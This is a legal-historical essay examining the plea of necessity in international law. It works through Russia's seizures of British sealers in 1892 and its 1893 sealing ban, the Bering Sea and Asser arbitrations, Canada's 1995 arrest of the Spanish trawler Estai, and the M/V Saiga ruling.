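Russia seized six British schooners in 1892 and interfered with five other ships. *Law Officers to Foreign Office*, a report of 23 November 1892 by the British government's senior legal advisers, lists the six seizures, the taking of three hunting boats from a seventh schooner, the W. P. Sayward, and the loss of a boat with three men in it from an eighth, the E. B. Marvin. Later papers in the Public Record Office record that the Russians caught boats from the Marvin and the Annie Moore on the rookery, and boarded the C. H. Tupper and the W. P. Hall on suspicion. The Hall's master said that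 a Russian captain had ordered him out of "Russian waters" and defined these as the whole area where seals could be found.

The crews said the Ariel was 30 to 40 miles from land, the Willie McGowan 42 and the Rosie Olsen 30. Russia's official figures were lower, but even by those figures, every ship was well beyond three miles.

| Schooner | Miles from land (Russian account) | Owner's claim | Russia's position in 1893 |
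|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel | 22 | $44,016 | Willing to assess compensation |
| Willie McGowan | 21 | $35,409 | Willing to assess compensation |
| Rosie Olsen | 13 | $22,809 | Seizure lawful |
| Vancouver Belle | 18 | $36,030 | Seizure lawful |
| Marie | 8 | $29,450 | Seizure lawful |
| Carmolite | 28 | $28,649 | Seizure lawful |

The Russians landed the crews of the Ariel, the Willie McGowan and the Rosie Olsen at Petropavlovsk, in Kamchatka. The men complained of ill-treatment, which Russia denied, accusing them of rioting ashore. Russia also reported that the captors had released the Vancouver Belle, the Marie and the Carmolite with a warning. This probably referred to the people on board, because the papers Russia later supplied on the Vancouver Belle and the Carmolite included sentences of confiscation. Russia returned the Rosie Olsen. A Russian notice of 1881–82 provided for the confiscation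 of a poaching vessel and its cargo, and the shipowners included lost skins in their claims.

### Russia's case for the seizures

Russian officials argued in 1892 that the schooners, or their boats, had poached inside the three-mile limit, and that a cruiser that saw them do it could chase them out to sea. Russia did not claim that it could police the open sea to save the seals. Ten years earlier, its foreign minister, Nikolai de Giers, had told an American diplomat that the hunting ban applied strictly to Russian territorial waters, according to a memorandum in the Public Record Office.

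This argument depended on the facts of each case. The governor of the Commander Islands, aboard the steamer Kotik, had the Marie seized on the ground that its boats had hunted close to shore. He also seized the Rosie Olsen. According to the Russians, its crew had signalled to its boats and run for the open sea when they saw smoke, but according to the Canadians, the ship had been becalmed for four hours and had not tried to escape. Even the Russian officers said the Carmolite was outside territorial waters when they first sighted it. The commander of the cruiser Zabiaka apparently seized the Vancouver Belle because he assumed that the Sayward's boats, which he had just caught, belonged to it.

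Britain could not reject the principle of pursuit outright. In 1890 its law officers had accepted Russia's seizure of the sealer Araunah, even if the ship was outside the three-mile limit, because its boats were fishing inside it. In 1891 they had found nothing unlawful in Chile's seizure of a British ship, the St. Mary's Bay, outside the limit. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Rosebery, thought it would be hard to object to a seizure if the offence, the flight and the chase had been continuous. He even saw a case for allowing a chase that began after the ship had got away, if the cruiser started as soon as it could.

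The law officers, Sir Charles Russell and John Rigby, agreed with Rosebery in November 1892. They also warned that Britain's case would be much stronger, morally as well as legally, if it could deny that the ships had been poaching. The draft protest they reviewed argued only that no proper pursuit had taken place.

A year later the law officers took a narrower view, in a report of 3 November 1893 also held by the Public Record Office. They said a state could arrest an offender outside its waters only after a "hot and continuous" pursuit that began at the time of the offence. The pursuit had to leave no reasonable doubt that the cruiser had caught the right ship, without relying on anything found on board. A ship was liable for what its boats did with the master's consent. But the law officers did not accept that a state could search a ship on suspicion and then use what it found to justify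 a seizure, unless a treaty allowed such searches. They advised the government not to abandon any of the claims until it had better information.

The survival of the herd did not enter into the legal argument over the 1892 seizures. These exchanges concern factual details such as logbooks, boats and smoke on the horizon. If the poaching charges were true and the pursuit was continuous, Russia was enforcing its own law and had no breach to excuse. If the charges were false, the danger to the species did not make the ships guilty of poaching.

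### The claims for the British ships

A Russian commission reviewed the seizures, and its findings reached Britain in June 1893. Russia was prepared to assess compensation for the Ariel and the Willie McGowan, but regarded the other four seizures as lawful. In a letter of 18 July 1895, the Foreign Office was still asking the Attorney General how much to demand for the Ariel and the Willie McGowan.

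The Attorney General, Sir Richard Webster, replied on 10 August with rules for calculating the loss. An owner who had lost a ship permanently should claim its value with interest, plus an amount for the rest of the season. He should not also charge for wages, food and ammunition, which he would have used up anyway. Webster thought several of the claims greatly exaggerated. The government's reviewer, a Mr Anderson, had already cut the Rosie Olsen's claim from $22,809 to $7,719.

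Webster also doubted the sealers' honesty. In the second part of his opinion, kept by the Public Record Office, he called the Marie's story very suspicious because nobody had written up its log for four days. He had the same suspicion about the Rosie Olsen. The law officers of 1893 had thought the seizure of the Carmolite unjustified on the evidence they had, but Webster had little doubt that its boats had been inside Russian waters. He expected Britain to drop the case eventually. He wanted a joint commission to hear the witnesses because the written accounts contradicted each other. Three years after the seizures, Russia had admitted liability for only two ships, and the two governments had not agreed how much it would pay for them.

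### The ban of 1893 and the exchange of letters

The Russian foreign minister announced the ban in a letter to the British ambassador, Sir Robert Morier, dated 24 February 1893 (12 February in the Russian calendar). He said immediate provisional measures were absolutely necessary because the hunting season was about to open. He argued that exceptional circumstances had forced Russia to take them, and compared its position to force majeure and self-defence. He also looked forward to an agreement that would settle the question permanently.

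Neither comparison fits, because Russia could have complied with the law and had not been attacked. But the argument closely resembles a plea of necessity, which is why the International Law Commission cites the letter. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, doubts that officials who use such words in environmental cases are making a legal claim.

Russia held the United States and Britain partly responsible for the special circumstances. According to Hansard, Sir Edward Grey, a junior foreign minister, told the Commons on 23 March 1893 that Russia did not wish to dispute the recognised rules on territorial waters, but wanted special measures because of the interim arrangement Britain had already made with the United States. He said the measures were proposals under discussion and that the 1892 seizures were still under examination.

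Rosebery replied to Russia on 17 March with terms for an interim agreement. Russia repeated them in its answer of 6 April, published as the U.S. Department of State's *Note of the Russian Minister of Foreign Affairs to Sir Robert Morier*. Britain would forbid its subjects to hunt in the 10-mile and 30-mile zones and would send cruisers to help enforce the ban. Russian cruisers could capture British ships in the zones outside territorial waters, but would have to hand them over to a British cruiser or the nearest British authority. In return, Russia would limit its killing on the islands and let a British agent visit them, and British ships would keep access to Russian ports. The agreement would not apply retroactively, particularly to the ships captured in 1892.

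Giers began his answer by saying that Britain had misread his February letter. He had written it to notify Britain of measures of "legitimate defense made provisionally necessary by exceptional circumstances", not to propose an agreement. If he had been proposing one, he said, he would have asked for a complete stop to hunting on the open sea in return for any limit on the hunt on land, and he would have reserved Russia's freedom to extend its protection of the seals beyond territorial waters. On his account, the ban did not need British consent.

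He then accepted nearly everything that Rosebery had offered. Russia would kill no more than 30,000 seals on the islands that year, instead of the average of 50,000 provided for in its contract with a private company. It agreed to the agent's visit, the use of the ports and the exclusion of past captures. He objected only to handing over captured ships. He said Russian cruisers would spend the whole season searching for British cruisers or sailing 3,000 miles to Victoria, in British Columbia, instead of guarding the seals. The promise to return captured Russian ships was worthless, he added, because no Russian ships hunted seals at sea. He asked that, for 1893, only Russian cruisers patrol the zones and that they take offenders to Petropavlovsk.

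Hansard records that by 1 June the British government could present Parliament with its correspondence on an agreement to protect Russian sealing interests during 1893. In the same year Parliament passed the Seal Fishery (North Pacific) Act, which let the government forbid British ships to hunt seals in parts of the ocean. The United States made an agreement with Russia in May 1894, and Grey later told the Commons that its main provisions were similar to those of the British one.

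### Would the ban have met the modern conditions?

The ban would be easier to justify under Article 25 than the seizures, but the defence would probably still fail. Russia could show an essential interest, since the seals were a valuable resource and a species at risk. The peril was grave and imminent because hunters were about to sail. The burden on Britain was modest, because its sealers lost a belt of sea around the islands and could hunt beyond it.

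Russia's ban has difficulty meeting the "only way" condition. Rosebery offered a British ban on sealing in the same zones three weeks after the Russian letter, and the two governments reached an agreement about two months later. An agreement was therefore a realistic alternative. Giers answered in April that there had not been time to negotiate one before the season, because it would raise questions of principle. He may have been right about how matters looked in February, and the ban may well have made Britain move so quickly. But Russia announced its own measures before trying the lawful route of seeking an agreement.

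Russia's own hunt also weakens the plea. Russia could cut its annual kill on land by 20,000 without anyone's permission, but it offered to do so only after Britain asked. Killing only young males on land does less harm per seal than shooting mothers at sea, so the cut might not have been enough. Still, it was a lawful step that Russia had not taken when it wrote of absolute necessity. If years of killing on land had contributed to the decline, a tribunal might also reject the plea under the second paragraph of Article 25.

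Nobody had to decide these questions, because Britain negotiated instead of contesting the ban. Once Britain had agreed to the zones, Russia could rely on that consent and no longer needed an excuse for acting against British ships there on the agreed terms.

### The Bering Sea award of August 1893

Meanwhile, arbitrators in Paris were considering whether a coastal state had any right to protect seals on the high seas. Duane explains in *The Decision of the Behring Sea Arbitrators* that the dispute began in 1886, when the United States seized three Canadian sealers in the Bering Sea and Britain protested that they had been more than three miles from land. Russia was not a party and the award did not bind it, but the American claim was similar to its own.

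The tribunal gave its decision on 15 August 1893. Gresham, the American Secretary of State, sent the text to his ambassador in London in *Mr. Gresham to Mr. Bayard*. The arbitrators found by five votes to two, with both American members in the minority, that the United States had no right of protection or property in the seals outside the ordinary three-mile limit. A larger majority rejected the argument that Russia had once held such rights and passed them on with Alaska. Russia had claimed 100 Italian miles of the Bering Sea in 1821, but within a few years it had accepted that its jurisdiction reached only as far as a cannon shot from shore, and it had not exercised wider rights since.

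The award rules out any argument that Russia's 30-mile zone was simply an exercise of a coastal state's rights. It leaves open a plea of necessity, because the arbitrators had to decide what rights the United States had, not whether an emergency could excuse a breach.

The award supports Russia's claim that the seals were in danger. The treaty behind the arbitration allowed the tribunal to draw up joint rules if the United States lost on the question of right, and a majority found such rules necessary. They banned all sealing by British and American citizens within 60 miles of the Pribilof Islands, twice the radius that Russia had claimed around its own islands. They also closed a large part of the North Pacific from May to July and prohibited firearms in the Bering Sea hunt. Most of the arbitrators were unwilling to give the United States any special right, yet the majority thought the herds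 needed more protection than Russia had demanded. But these rules took effect through an agreement between the states concerned, which Russia had lacked in February.

### The American claims of 1902

Russia had also stopped American ships, and its treatment of them did go to arbitration. In 1900 the two governments agreed to submit four cases to a Dutch jurist, Tobias Asser, who was to apply the law in force when each seizure took place. He decided all four against Russia on 29 November 1902, and the decisions appear together in Asser (1902), *Award, United States of America v. Russia*.

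The cases of the James Hamilton Lewis and the C. H. White most resembled the British ones. A Russian cruiser captured the James Hamilton Lewis in August 1891, about 20 miles from Copper Island according to the Americans and 11 or 12 according to Russia. Another captured the C. H. White in July 1892, about 23 miles from the Russian coast according to Russia, although Asser's reasons mistakenly repeat the distances from the other case. The mistake made no difference, since both sides accepted that each ship was outside territorial waters. In both cases Russia confiscated the ship, imprisoned the crew, and argued that the crew had probably poached inside those waters and that its cruisers could therefore pursue them.

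Asser held that a state's jurisdiction ended at the edge of its territorial sea unless a treaty provided otherwise, so a warship could not chase an offender beyond it. He did not examine the evidence of poaching. His rule was less favourable to Russia than either the British law officers' view or the law today, since the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea permits hot pursuit. Under his rule, all six seizures in the British cases would have been unlawful, whatever the boats had been doing.

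Russia also argued that the United States could hardly complain when another state claimed wide powers to save the seals, since it had done the same in the Bering Sea. Asser answered that such a policy might be a desirable basis for an agreement, but could bind nobody without one. A later agreement between Russia and the United States could not change the law that had applied at the time of the seizures.

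In the other two cases Russia admitted that it owed something. The Russian captain who stopped the schooner Kate and Anna reported, in a document published by the U.S. Department of State, that there were "absolutely no convincing proofs" against it. He took only its 124 skins, because its logbook was irregular. The Cape Horn Pigeon was a whaler, not a sealer, and a naval lieutenant had seized it by mistake in the Sea of Okhotsk.

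| Ship | Claimed | Awarded | Main items in the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn Pigeon | $80,700 | $38,750 | Five whales it would probably have caught; detention of the crew |
| James Hamilton Lewis | $101,336 | $28,588 | Ship, skins, lost catch; imprisonment of the crew |
| C. H. White | $150,720 | $32,444 | Ship, cargo, lost catch; imprisonment of the crew |
| Kate and Anna | Skins and lost catch | $1,488 | 124 skins at $12 each |

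The awards came to $101,270, plus interest at 6 per cent. The sums add up, but the text for the Kate and Anna wrongly gives $1,488 as the result of Russia's offer of $10 a skin, which would have been $1,240.

In the case of the whaler, Russia finally applied the language it had used in 1893 to a past seizure. In a pleading that the U.S. Department of State printed as *The "Cape Horn Pigeon"*, Russia said it had acted in a case of force majeure and legitimate defence, "owing to exceptional circumstances". In the same sentence it claimed to have been exercising a right, which is hard to reconcile with an appeal to exceptional circumstances. Russia had already admitted liability, but it wanted to pay only for the owners' actual losses and not for the whales they might have caught.

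Asser did not discuss the argument, and it did not reduce the damages. He awarded $28,500 for the lost whales, on the principle that damages should cover profits the victim could ordinarily have expected. The case was a poor test of necessity anyway, because seizing a whaler by mistake does nothing to save seals. Russia's defense of its capture of actual sealers is more telling, because it alleged poaching and cited American policy. If Russia had believed that the danger to the herd excused seizures on the high seas, it should have argued so in those cases.

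### What Britain conceded

Britain agreed to keep its sealers out of the zones for the coming season. Its terms, as Giers restated them, included no acknowledgement that Russia could have closed those waters alone, and Rosebery wanted captured ships returned to British authority. In exchange for the restriction, he got Russia to cut its own hunt and accept a British observer. Britain may have thought the Russian plea sound, but it seems more likely that it wanted a quiet season while its case against the United States was before the arbitrators in Paris. Accepting Russia's right to protect seals 30 miles out would have undermined Britain's own argument there.

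Britain made no concession about the ships taken in 1892. Rosebery expressly excluded them, and Giers accepted this on the ground that a Russian commission had already examined the captures under the general principles of international law. According to Hansard, the British government also published the correspondence on the seizures separately from the papers on the sealing agreement. In 1895 its lawyers were still preparing claims for the owners.

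## Canada's seizure of the Spanish trawler Estai in 1995

Canada seized the Estai because it could not protect a fish population that moved in and out of its waters while foreigners caught the fish just outside, much the same reason Russia gave for its sealing ban of 1893. On 9 March 1995, Canadian patrol vessels chased the Spanish trawler, fired warning shots and arrested it about 245 miles from the Canadian coast. Canada relied on a statute, passed ten months earlier, that applied Canadian fishing rules to foreign ships on the high seas.

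### A fish stock on both sides of the 200-mile line

A coastal state's exclusive economic zone can reach 200 nautical miles from the shore. Some fish stocks, called straddling stocks, live partly inside the zone and partly beyond it, so a state can limit its own boats and still lose the stock to foreign ships fishing outside. This is a large problem for Newfoundland because Canada's zone covers most of the Grand Banks, the shallow fishing grounds off the island, but not two productive areas called the Nose and the Tail. In 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery after the stock collapsed, putting thousands of Newfoundlanders out of work.

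States whose ships fish a straddling stock on the high seas have a duty to cooperate in conserving it. Off Newfoundland they do so through the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), created by a 1978 convention. Canada and the European Community, which represented Spain and Portugal, were both members. *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda* (Oda, 1998), by an International Court of Justice judge who specialized in the law of the sea, explains how the system worked. NAFO's Fisheries Commission proposes catch limits and other measures for the Regulatory Area, the waters beyond any state's fishing zone. Adopted proposals bind every member except those that lodge an objection. Nothing in the convention allows a coastal state to make or enforce its own rules in the Regulatory Area.

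The 1995 dispute was over Greenland halibut, a slow-growing flatfish that Canadians call turbot. Chatterjee (1995), in *Canada averts fish war but nets evidence against Spain*, a news report from the week after the arrest, described it as one of the last commercial species in the area. NAFO set a ceiling of 27,000 tonnes for the year, about half of the previous year's catch. Canada received 60 per cent of this, or 70 per cent by Chatterjee's account, and the Community 12 per cent. The Community objected and set itself a quota of 69 per cent, about 18,600 tonnes instead of 3,200. Together with Canada's 60 per cent, this came to 129 per cent of the ceiling, even without other countries' catches.

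The Community thought Canada's share was too large. Canadians replied that they had fished the Grand Banks for decades, while the Spanish and Portuguese had fished there for only four years. A Greenpeace campaigner told Chatterjee that over five years from 1986 the Community had reported catching 478,000 tonnes more than the 115,000 that NAFO allowed it. If so, Canada had some reason to think that NAFO could not restrain the European fleet. But the Community's quota, though it may have been very bad for the fish, did not violate NAFO's rules, because the Community had used a procedure that Canada accepted when it joined the convention.

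### How Canada prepared

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. Many states consent in advance by a general declaration, often with exceptions. On 10 May 1994 Canada replaced its declaration with one that kept three older exceptions and added a fourth. The fourth covered disputes about conservation and management measures Canada took against vessels fishing in the NAFO Regulatory Area, and about the enforcement of those measures.

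On the same day the government introduced a bill to amend the Coastal Fisheries Protection Act, and it became law two days later. The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (Spain v. Canada)* (1998), which ended Spain's lawsuit, reproduces the main provisions. Parliament said that the straddling stocks of the Grand Banks were "threatened with extinction" and that some foreign ships were undermining efforts to conserve them. It said the new ban was meant to let Canada take "urgent action necessary to prevent further destruction of those stocks" while it kept seeking an international solution.

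Those words would suit a plea of necessity, but the rest of the Act was ordinary police legislation. Canadian officers could board and inspect fishing vessels in the Regulatory Area, and search them with a warrant, or without one if the situation was too urgent to get one. They could also use force likely to disable a foreign ship if they reasonably believed they needed it to arrest the master. The Act also treated certain crimes committed aboard an offending ship on the high seas as crimes committed in Canada.

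At first the government applied these powers only to stateless ships and to ships from six registers, including Belize, Panama and Sierra Leone. On 3 March 1995 it added Spain and Portugal. The new regulations prohibited their ships from fishing for Greenland halibut on the Grand Banks outside the Canadian zone, and in a neighbouring area, from 3 March to 31 December "in any year".

The wording makes necessity harder to plead, because the plea covers only what the danger strictly requires, and only while the danger lasts. Canada had closed the fishery to two countries for ten months of every year, with no end date. The ban was also total, so Spanish ships could not catch any of the share that NAFO had given the Community. Canada could answer that they had already caught that share. On 5 March it warned European vessels by radio that they had fished enough and that it would seize them if they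 continued.

### The chase and the arrest

The warnings kept Spanish ships away for a few days. Spain withdrew them from the area, held consultations and then ordered them back, according to a summary of a later lawsuit by the Estai's owner in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases. The Estai, a freezer trawler owned by the firm José Pereira e Hijos in Vigo, was among the ships that returned.

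Spain attached its diplomatic correspondence with Canada to the application that opened its case, which the International Court of Justice published as *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1995). On 9 March a senior Canadian official told the Spanish embassy that Canada would take any measures to stop overfishing, and mentioned "disabling force on vessels". He asked Spain to tell its fleet not to resist, and said Spain would be responsible for any damage that resistance caused.

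The two governments described the chase very differently. According to Canada, its inspectors tried to board the Estai as international practice allowed. The crew threw the boarding ladders into the sea, cut the trawl net and fled, while other Spanish ships surrounded the three Canadian vessels and tried to obstruct them. The patrol boat ordered the Estai to stop several times. After getting authorisation, it fired four warning shots across the bow. The captain gave up, and the inspectors boarded without using force.

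Spain said that men with automatic weapons repeatedly tried to board from small boats, and that the Canadians used gunfire to intimidate the crew and put their lives at risk. It said the patrol boat Leonard J. Cowley had fired a 50-mm gun. The ship's owner later blamed another vessel, the Cape Roger. The gun was probably a .50-calibre machine gun, which is much smaller. The owner also complained that the Cape Roger had come dangerously close, that the chase had continued through thick fog and that a third ship had used its water cannon.

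Canadian officers boarded the Estai shortly before five in the afternoon, Ottawa time. They took the ship to St. John's, Newfoundland, where they let the crew go, confiscated part of the catch, and charged the master with illegally fishing for Greenland halibut and resisting the officers. A judge released the master on 12 March on bail of 8,000 Canadian dollars, and the ship on 15 March against a bond of 500,000. The owner paid but declared it did not recognise Canada's jurisdiction.

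Canadian vessels recovered the abandoned net on 14 March. The Canadians reported that its mesh was less than half the legal minimum. Chatterjee gives the sizes as 60 and 130 centimetres, evidently meaning millimetres. The Canadians also said they had found a secret compartment on the ship with 25 tonnes of American plaice in it, a species NAFO had banned its members from catching.

These discoveries greatly helped Canada with public opinion, because the crew now looked like cheats rather than victims of a quarrel over quotas. They helped its legal case much less. Canada had arrested the Estai for catching halibut, which was an offence only under Canadian law, and most of the evidence about nets and plaice emerged after the arrest. In 1893, British lawyers had refused to let Russia justify a seizure by what its officers later found on board. Even if a breach of NAFO's rules had been proven,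 it would have been up to Spain, which remained responsible for prosecuting its own ships, to punish it.

### Did Canada plead necessity?

In a diplomatic note on 10 March, Canada said it had been "obliged to arrest" the trawler and that the arrest was "necessary in order to put a stop to the overfishing of Greenland halibut". It said the European Union's position had "forced Canada to take measures of coercion". It also said its prime minister had proposed to the president of the European Commission that both sides stop fishing for halibut outside the 200-mile line for 60 days while they negotiated. The fisheries minister, Brian Tobin, had announced on the day of the arrest that Canada's own fishermen would stop for 60 days on both sides of the line.

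A government pleading necessity would want to prove these facts: a danger, a peaceful alternative that the other side had turned down, and some restraint of its own. But the plea also requires the government to accept that its act would otherwise be unlawful, and Canada did not accept that. It claimed a right to act and used the emergency to explain why it had exercised that right. It wrote that its inspectors had followed international practice and had seized the ship because they had reason to believe it had broken Canadian law. A month later, it formally maintained that the legislation was consistent with customary international law and the NAFO convention.

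Spain pointed out that Canada had taken a different view in May 1990, when its government acknowledged in an official fisheries publication that international law did not yet permit a coastal state to impose management measures unilaterally beyond 200 miles. Spain said it knew of no change in the law since then. Canada's decision to keep such disputes away from the International Court of Justice also suggests that it doubted its case, but this is weaker evidence because a government may avoid a court for other reasons. An order to suspend enforcement in the middle of the fishing season could have harmed Canada as much as losing the case years later.

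Canada would have had a respectable plea of necessity, stronger than Hungary's in the Danube dam case. The fish stock was an essential interest on any reasonable view. Hungary's fears had rested largely on gaps in its knowledge, whereas Canada could point to a catch limit that an international body had just set at about half of the previous year's catch. Spain lost the use of one trawler for six days and part of the fish on board. The seizure was also a serious affront to Spain's authority over its ships, but a tribunal might have given that authority less weight than the survival of a fishery.

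Canada would have had difficulty meeting the "only way" condition, because the International Law Commission counts cooperation through international organisations as an alternative. The Spanish fleet had left the area for a few days after the new regulations, and the two sides reached an agreement six weeks after the arrest. But the fleet had come back, the Community had not accepted the 60-day pause, and the agreement might never have come about without the seizure. Canada would have an arguable case under Manton's version of the test, which counts an alternative only if it would have worked. It would still have to explain why a danger that threatened the stock over a season required it to seize a ship six days after announcing the ban.

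### Protests from Spain and the Community

Spain protested on the day of the arrest and again the next day. It said that Canada had breached the rule giving the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas. It also said that the arrest violated the NAFO convention and that a "presumed concern to conserve fisheries" could in no way justify it. Spain demanded that Canada release the ship and crew and repeal the legislation, and it reserved the right to claim compensation.

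The European Community and its member states sent their own note on 10 March. They called the arrest a lawless act against the sovereignty of a member state and said it "cannot be justified by any means". They also complained that Canada was undermining United Nations negotiations on straddling fish stocks. The Community's chief trade negotiator, Leon Brittan, told reporters that the Canadians had "taken the law into their own hands".

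This reaction was much clearer than Liberia's silence over the Torrey Canyon. Spain and the Community disputed the state of the halibut stock, but they also denied that a state could enforce conservation alone against foreign ships on the high seas, whatever the facts. Canada had not pleaded necessity, so they had no such plea to reject, but their language strongly suggests that they would have rejected one.

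Canada had sympathisers inside the Community. Britain resisted Spanish calls for sanctions, and fishing boats in Cornwall flew the Canadian flag. British and Irish fishermen had their own grievances against the Spanish fleet, and the previous summer Spain had accused British, Irish and French boats of using illegal nets in the Bay of Biscay. This support is weak evidence of what the law permits. A government can find an ally's conduct understandable, or not want to punish it, without believing it lawful. The Community also sent its note in the name of all the member states, so Britain and Ireland had formally joined in calling the arrest illegal.

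### The Agreed Minute of April 1995

Canada and the Community settled the fishing dispute in an Agreed Minute with accompanying letters, which they signed in Brussels on 20 April 1995. They agreed on the year's total catch of Greenland halibut and on how to manage the stock. They also agreed to propose stricter inspection and enforcement measures to NAFO, and to apply some of these to their own fleets at once. This gave Canada much of what it had wanted, since its main complaint had been that nobody was controlling the Spanish ships.

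In return, Canada promised to repeal the regulations that applied its law to Spanish and Portuguese ships. The Community would treat any attempt to bring back such rules for a member state's ships as a breach of the agreement. Canada would treat the Community's persistent failure to control its vessels as a breach if serious violations followed.

The Community also insisted that Canada drop the prosecution. The Attorney General of Canada could not formally promise this in a diplomatic bargain, so the letters said only that he would consider the public interest when deciding. He ended the proceedings on 18 April, two days before the signing. The next day, Canada released the bond and repaid the bail with interest. It later returned the confiscated fish. On 1 May it removed Spain and Portugal from the regulations. NAFO adopted the new enforcement measures in September, and they became binding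 on all its members on 29 November.

Each side maintained its position on whether the Canadian legislation was compatible with customary international law and the NAFO convention. The letters also stated that paying the bond and the bail did not mean that the Community recognised the arrest as legal. Canada kept the 1994 Act, including its power to arrest foreign ships on the high seas, and gave up only the regulations that targeted two countries.

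Canada returned the money it had taken as security and paid no compensation under the agreement, so the repayment does not amount to an admission of fault. The Community's agreement to stricter inspection does not show that it accepted Canada's methods. As with Russia and Britain in 1893, the governments wanted a working fishery more than an answer to the legal question.

Later in 1995, states adopted a UN agreement on straddling and highly migratory fish stocks. It allows members of a regional fisheries body to board and inspect the ships of other parties on the high seas. Inspectors who find a violation must report it to the flag state, which can take over the case. If the violation is serious and the flag state fails to respond or act, the inspectors may have the ship brought to port. The Estai's illegal nets and hidden fish could well have counted as a serious violation, but Canada would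 have had to report them to Spain and give it a chance to act first. Negotiators had the recent seizure of the Estai in mind, but they declined to give coastal states a general power to act alone. The Intervention Convention of 1969, by contrast, lets a coastal state act against a leaking tanker without anyone's consent.

### Spain v. Canada

Spain had started its case at the International Court of Justice on 28 March, before the settlement, and continued it afterwards. It accused Canada of violating eleven principles of international law, including the freedom of fishing and the prohibition on using armed force. It asked the court to declare that the legislation had no effect against Spain and that the boarding had been unlawful. It also asked for compensation and an order that Canada not repeat its conduct.

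The court first had to decide whether Canada's exception of May 1994 covered the dispute. Spain had to argue that the case concerned Canada's right to exercise jurisdiction over Spanish ships on the high seas rather than conservation. Canada had to argue that fishing and jurisdiction were inseparable, and that the whole case had arisen from its conservation measures. Canada might have benefited from a discussion of the danger to the halibut, but it was trying to end the case early, while Spain, which wanted a hearing, was playing the danger down.

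On 4 December 1998, the judges decided by 12 votes to 5 that the court had no jurisdiction. They read the exception in a natural and reasonable way, taking into account what Canada had intended by it. They held that the Canadian measures were conservation and management measures in the ordinary sense, because their purpose was to conserve and manage fish. Spain had argued that the exception could not cover Canada's use of force, which it said violated the UN Charter. The majority replied that boarding, inspecting and seizing a fishing vessel, with minimal force for those purposes, fell within the usual meaning of enforcement.

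The ruling on force could help a state in Canada's position, because it treats a limited seizure at sea as police work. But it concerns only the meaning of Canada's declaration, and the court stressed that interpreting the exception did not prejudge whether the acts it covered were legal. A state can exclude even unlawful conduct from the court's jurisdiction, so the judgment is no authority for or against a plea of necessity.

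Oda voted with the majority but thought his colleagues had obscured the real dispute between the two countries. In his opinion, the issue was whether Canada had broken international law by exercising fisheries jurisdiction on the high seas, or was justified by its honest belief that the stocks urgently needed protection. This is the closest any judge came to the question of necessity. Oda did not answer it, and his wording is looser than Article 25, which requires more than an honest belief.

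### The owner's claim in the Canadian courts

The trawler's owner and master sued the Canadian government for damages, and in 2005 a Federal Court judge held that Canada had been legally entitled to arrest the ship in international waters. He rejected the argument by the owner's lawyers that the real purpose of the 1995 regulations was to help the Canadian fishing industry, finding that all the evidence pointed to a desire to preserve the halibut and strengthen international regulation. He also rejected the claims that the pursuing ships had been reckless or had used too much force, and noted that the master had decided, after the trial began, not to testify.

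The owner recovered only about 137,000 Canadian dollars: 74,787.82 for legal expenses and agents' fees in St. John's, 46,000 for lost fishing time and 16,264.75 for extra fuel and lubricants. The judge awarded these sums because the prosecution had been dropped and the circumstances were remarkable, but refused punitive damages. The owner also failed to prove a claim for ice damage.

Both sides appealed. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Hijos*, decided in January 2007, the Federal Court of Appeal rejected the owner's cross-appeal and confirmed that the Act authorised the regulations. It added that the government would not be liable for harm caused by a law later found invalid unless it had acted in bad faith, negligently or recklessly. In July the Supreme Court of Canada (2007) refused to hear a further appeal by the owner and the master.

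The Canadian courts decided that the arrest complied with Canadian law. They apply customary international law unless it conflicts with a statute, and Parliament had plainly authorised the arrest of foreign ships on the high seas. But a state cannot rely on its own legislation to excuse a breach of its obligations to another state, as Spain had pointed out in The Hague. The damages do not show whether a state must pay when it acts out of necessity, because the judge had held the arrest lawful. More usefully, he accepted after hearing evidence that Canada had really acted for conservation, which any plea of necessity would have had to establish.

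### A tribunal that did examine necessity: the M/V Saiga

Another arrest at sea did lead to a ruling on necessity. The Saiga was a small tanker, registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. On 27 October 1997 it refuelled three of them in Guinea's exclusive economic zone. The next morning Guinean customs boats caught it south of the zone's limit, fired on it and boarded it, wounding two people. Guinea took the ship to its capital, Conakry, and removed nearly 5,000 tonnes of fuel. A Guinean court convicted the master of smuggling.

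Saint Vincent brought the case before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which gave judgment in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* on 1 July 1999. Guinea argued that it could apply its customs laws to fuel sales anywhere within 250 kilometres of its coast. The Tribunal rejected this argument. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may apply its customs laws in its territorial sea and take limited measures to protect them in the belt just beyond it. In the rest of its economic zone, it may apply them only to artificial islands, installations and structures. Guinea also appealed to the public interest, saying that untaxed fuel sales deprived a developing country of considerable revenue. The Tribunal thought that such a broad principle would let coastal states curtail everyone else's rights in the zone.

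The Tribunal then considered whether necessity could excuse Guinea's actions. It applied the test from the Danube dam judgment, which was less than two years old, and rejected the plea in a few sentences. Guinea had produced no evidence that any essential interest was in grave and imminent peril. However important its tax revenue was, Guinea could have protected it without extending its customs laws into the economic zone. The Tribunal therefore did not need to compare Guinea's interests with those of Saint Vincent.

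Guinea's plea was so weak that the case shows little about how a tribunal would treat a strong one. Canada could have produced evidence of a danger, and a fish stock is harder to replace than lost taxes. But the Tribunal asked whether Guinea needed to extend its law to those waters, not just whether its officers needed to stop that ship. That approach would have made Canada's plea harder to sustain, because Canada would have had to justify a ten-month ban that returned every year, as well as the arrest on 9 March.

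Guinea also argued that it had caught the tanker in a lawful hot pursuit. The Tribunal found that the patrol boats had given no signal to stop that the ship could have seen or heard, and that any pursuit had been interrupted. It also held that Guinea had used excessive force. Officers should first signal a ship to stop, then try other measures, such as shots across the bow, and use force only as a last resort. The Guineans had fired live ammunition at a slow, heavily laden tanker without the proper signals and warnings, and kept shooting after they boarded. By Canada's account, its officers had followed roughly the required order with the Estai. The Tribunal ordered Guinea to pay Saint Vincent $2,123,357, plus interest.

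## Britain's destruction of the American steamer Caroline in 1837

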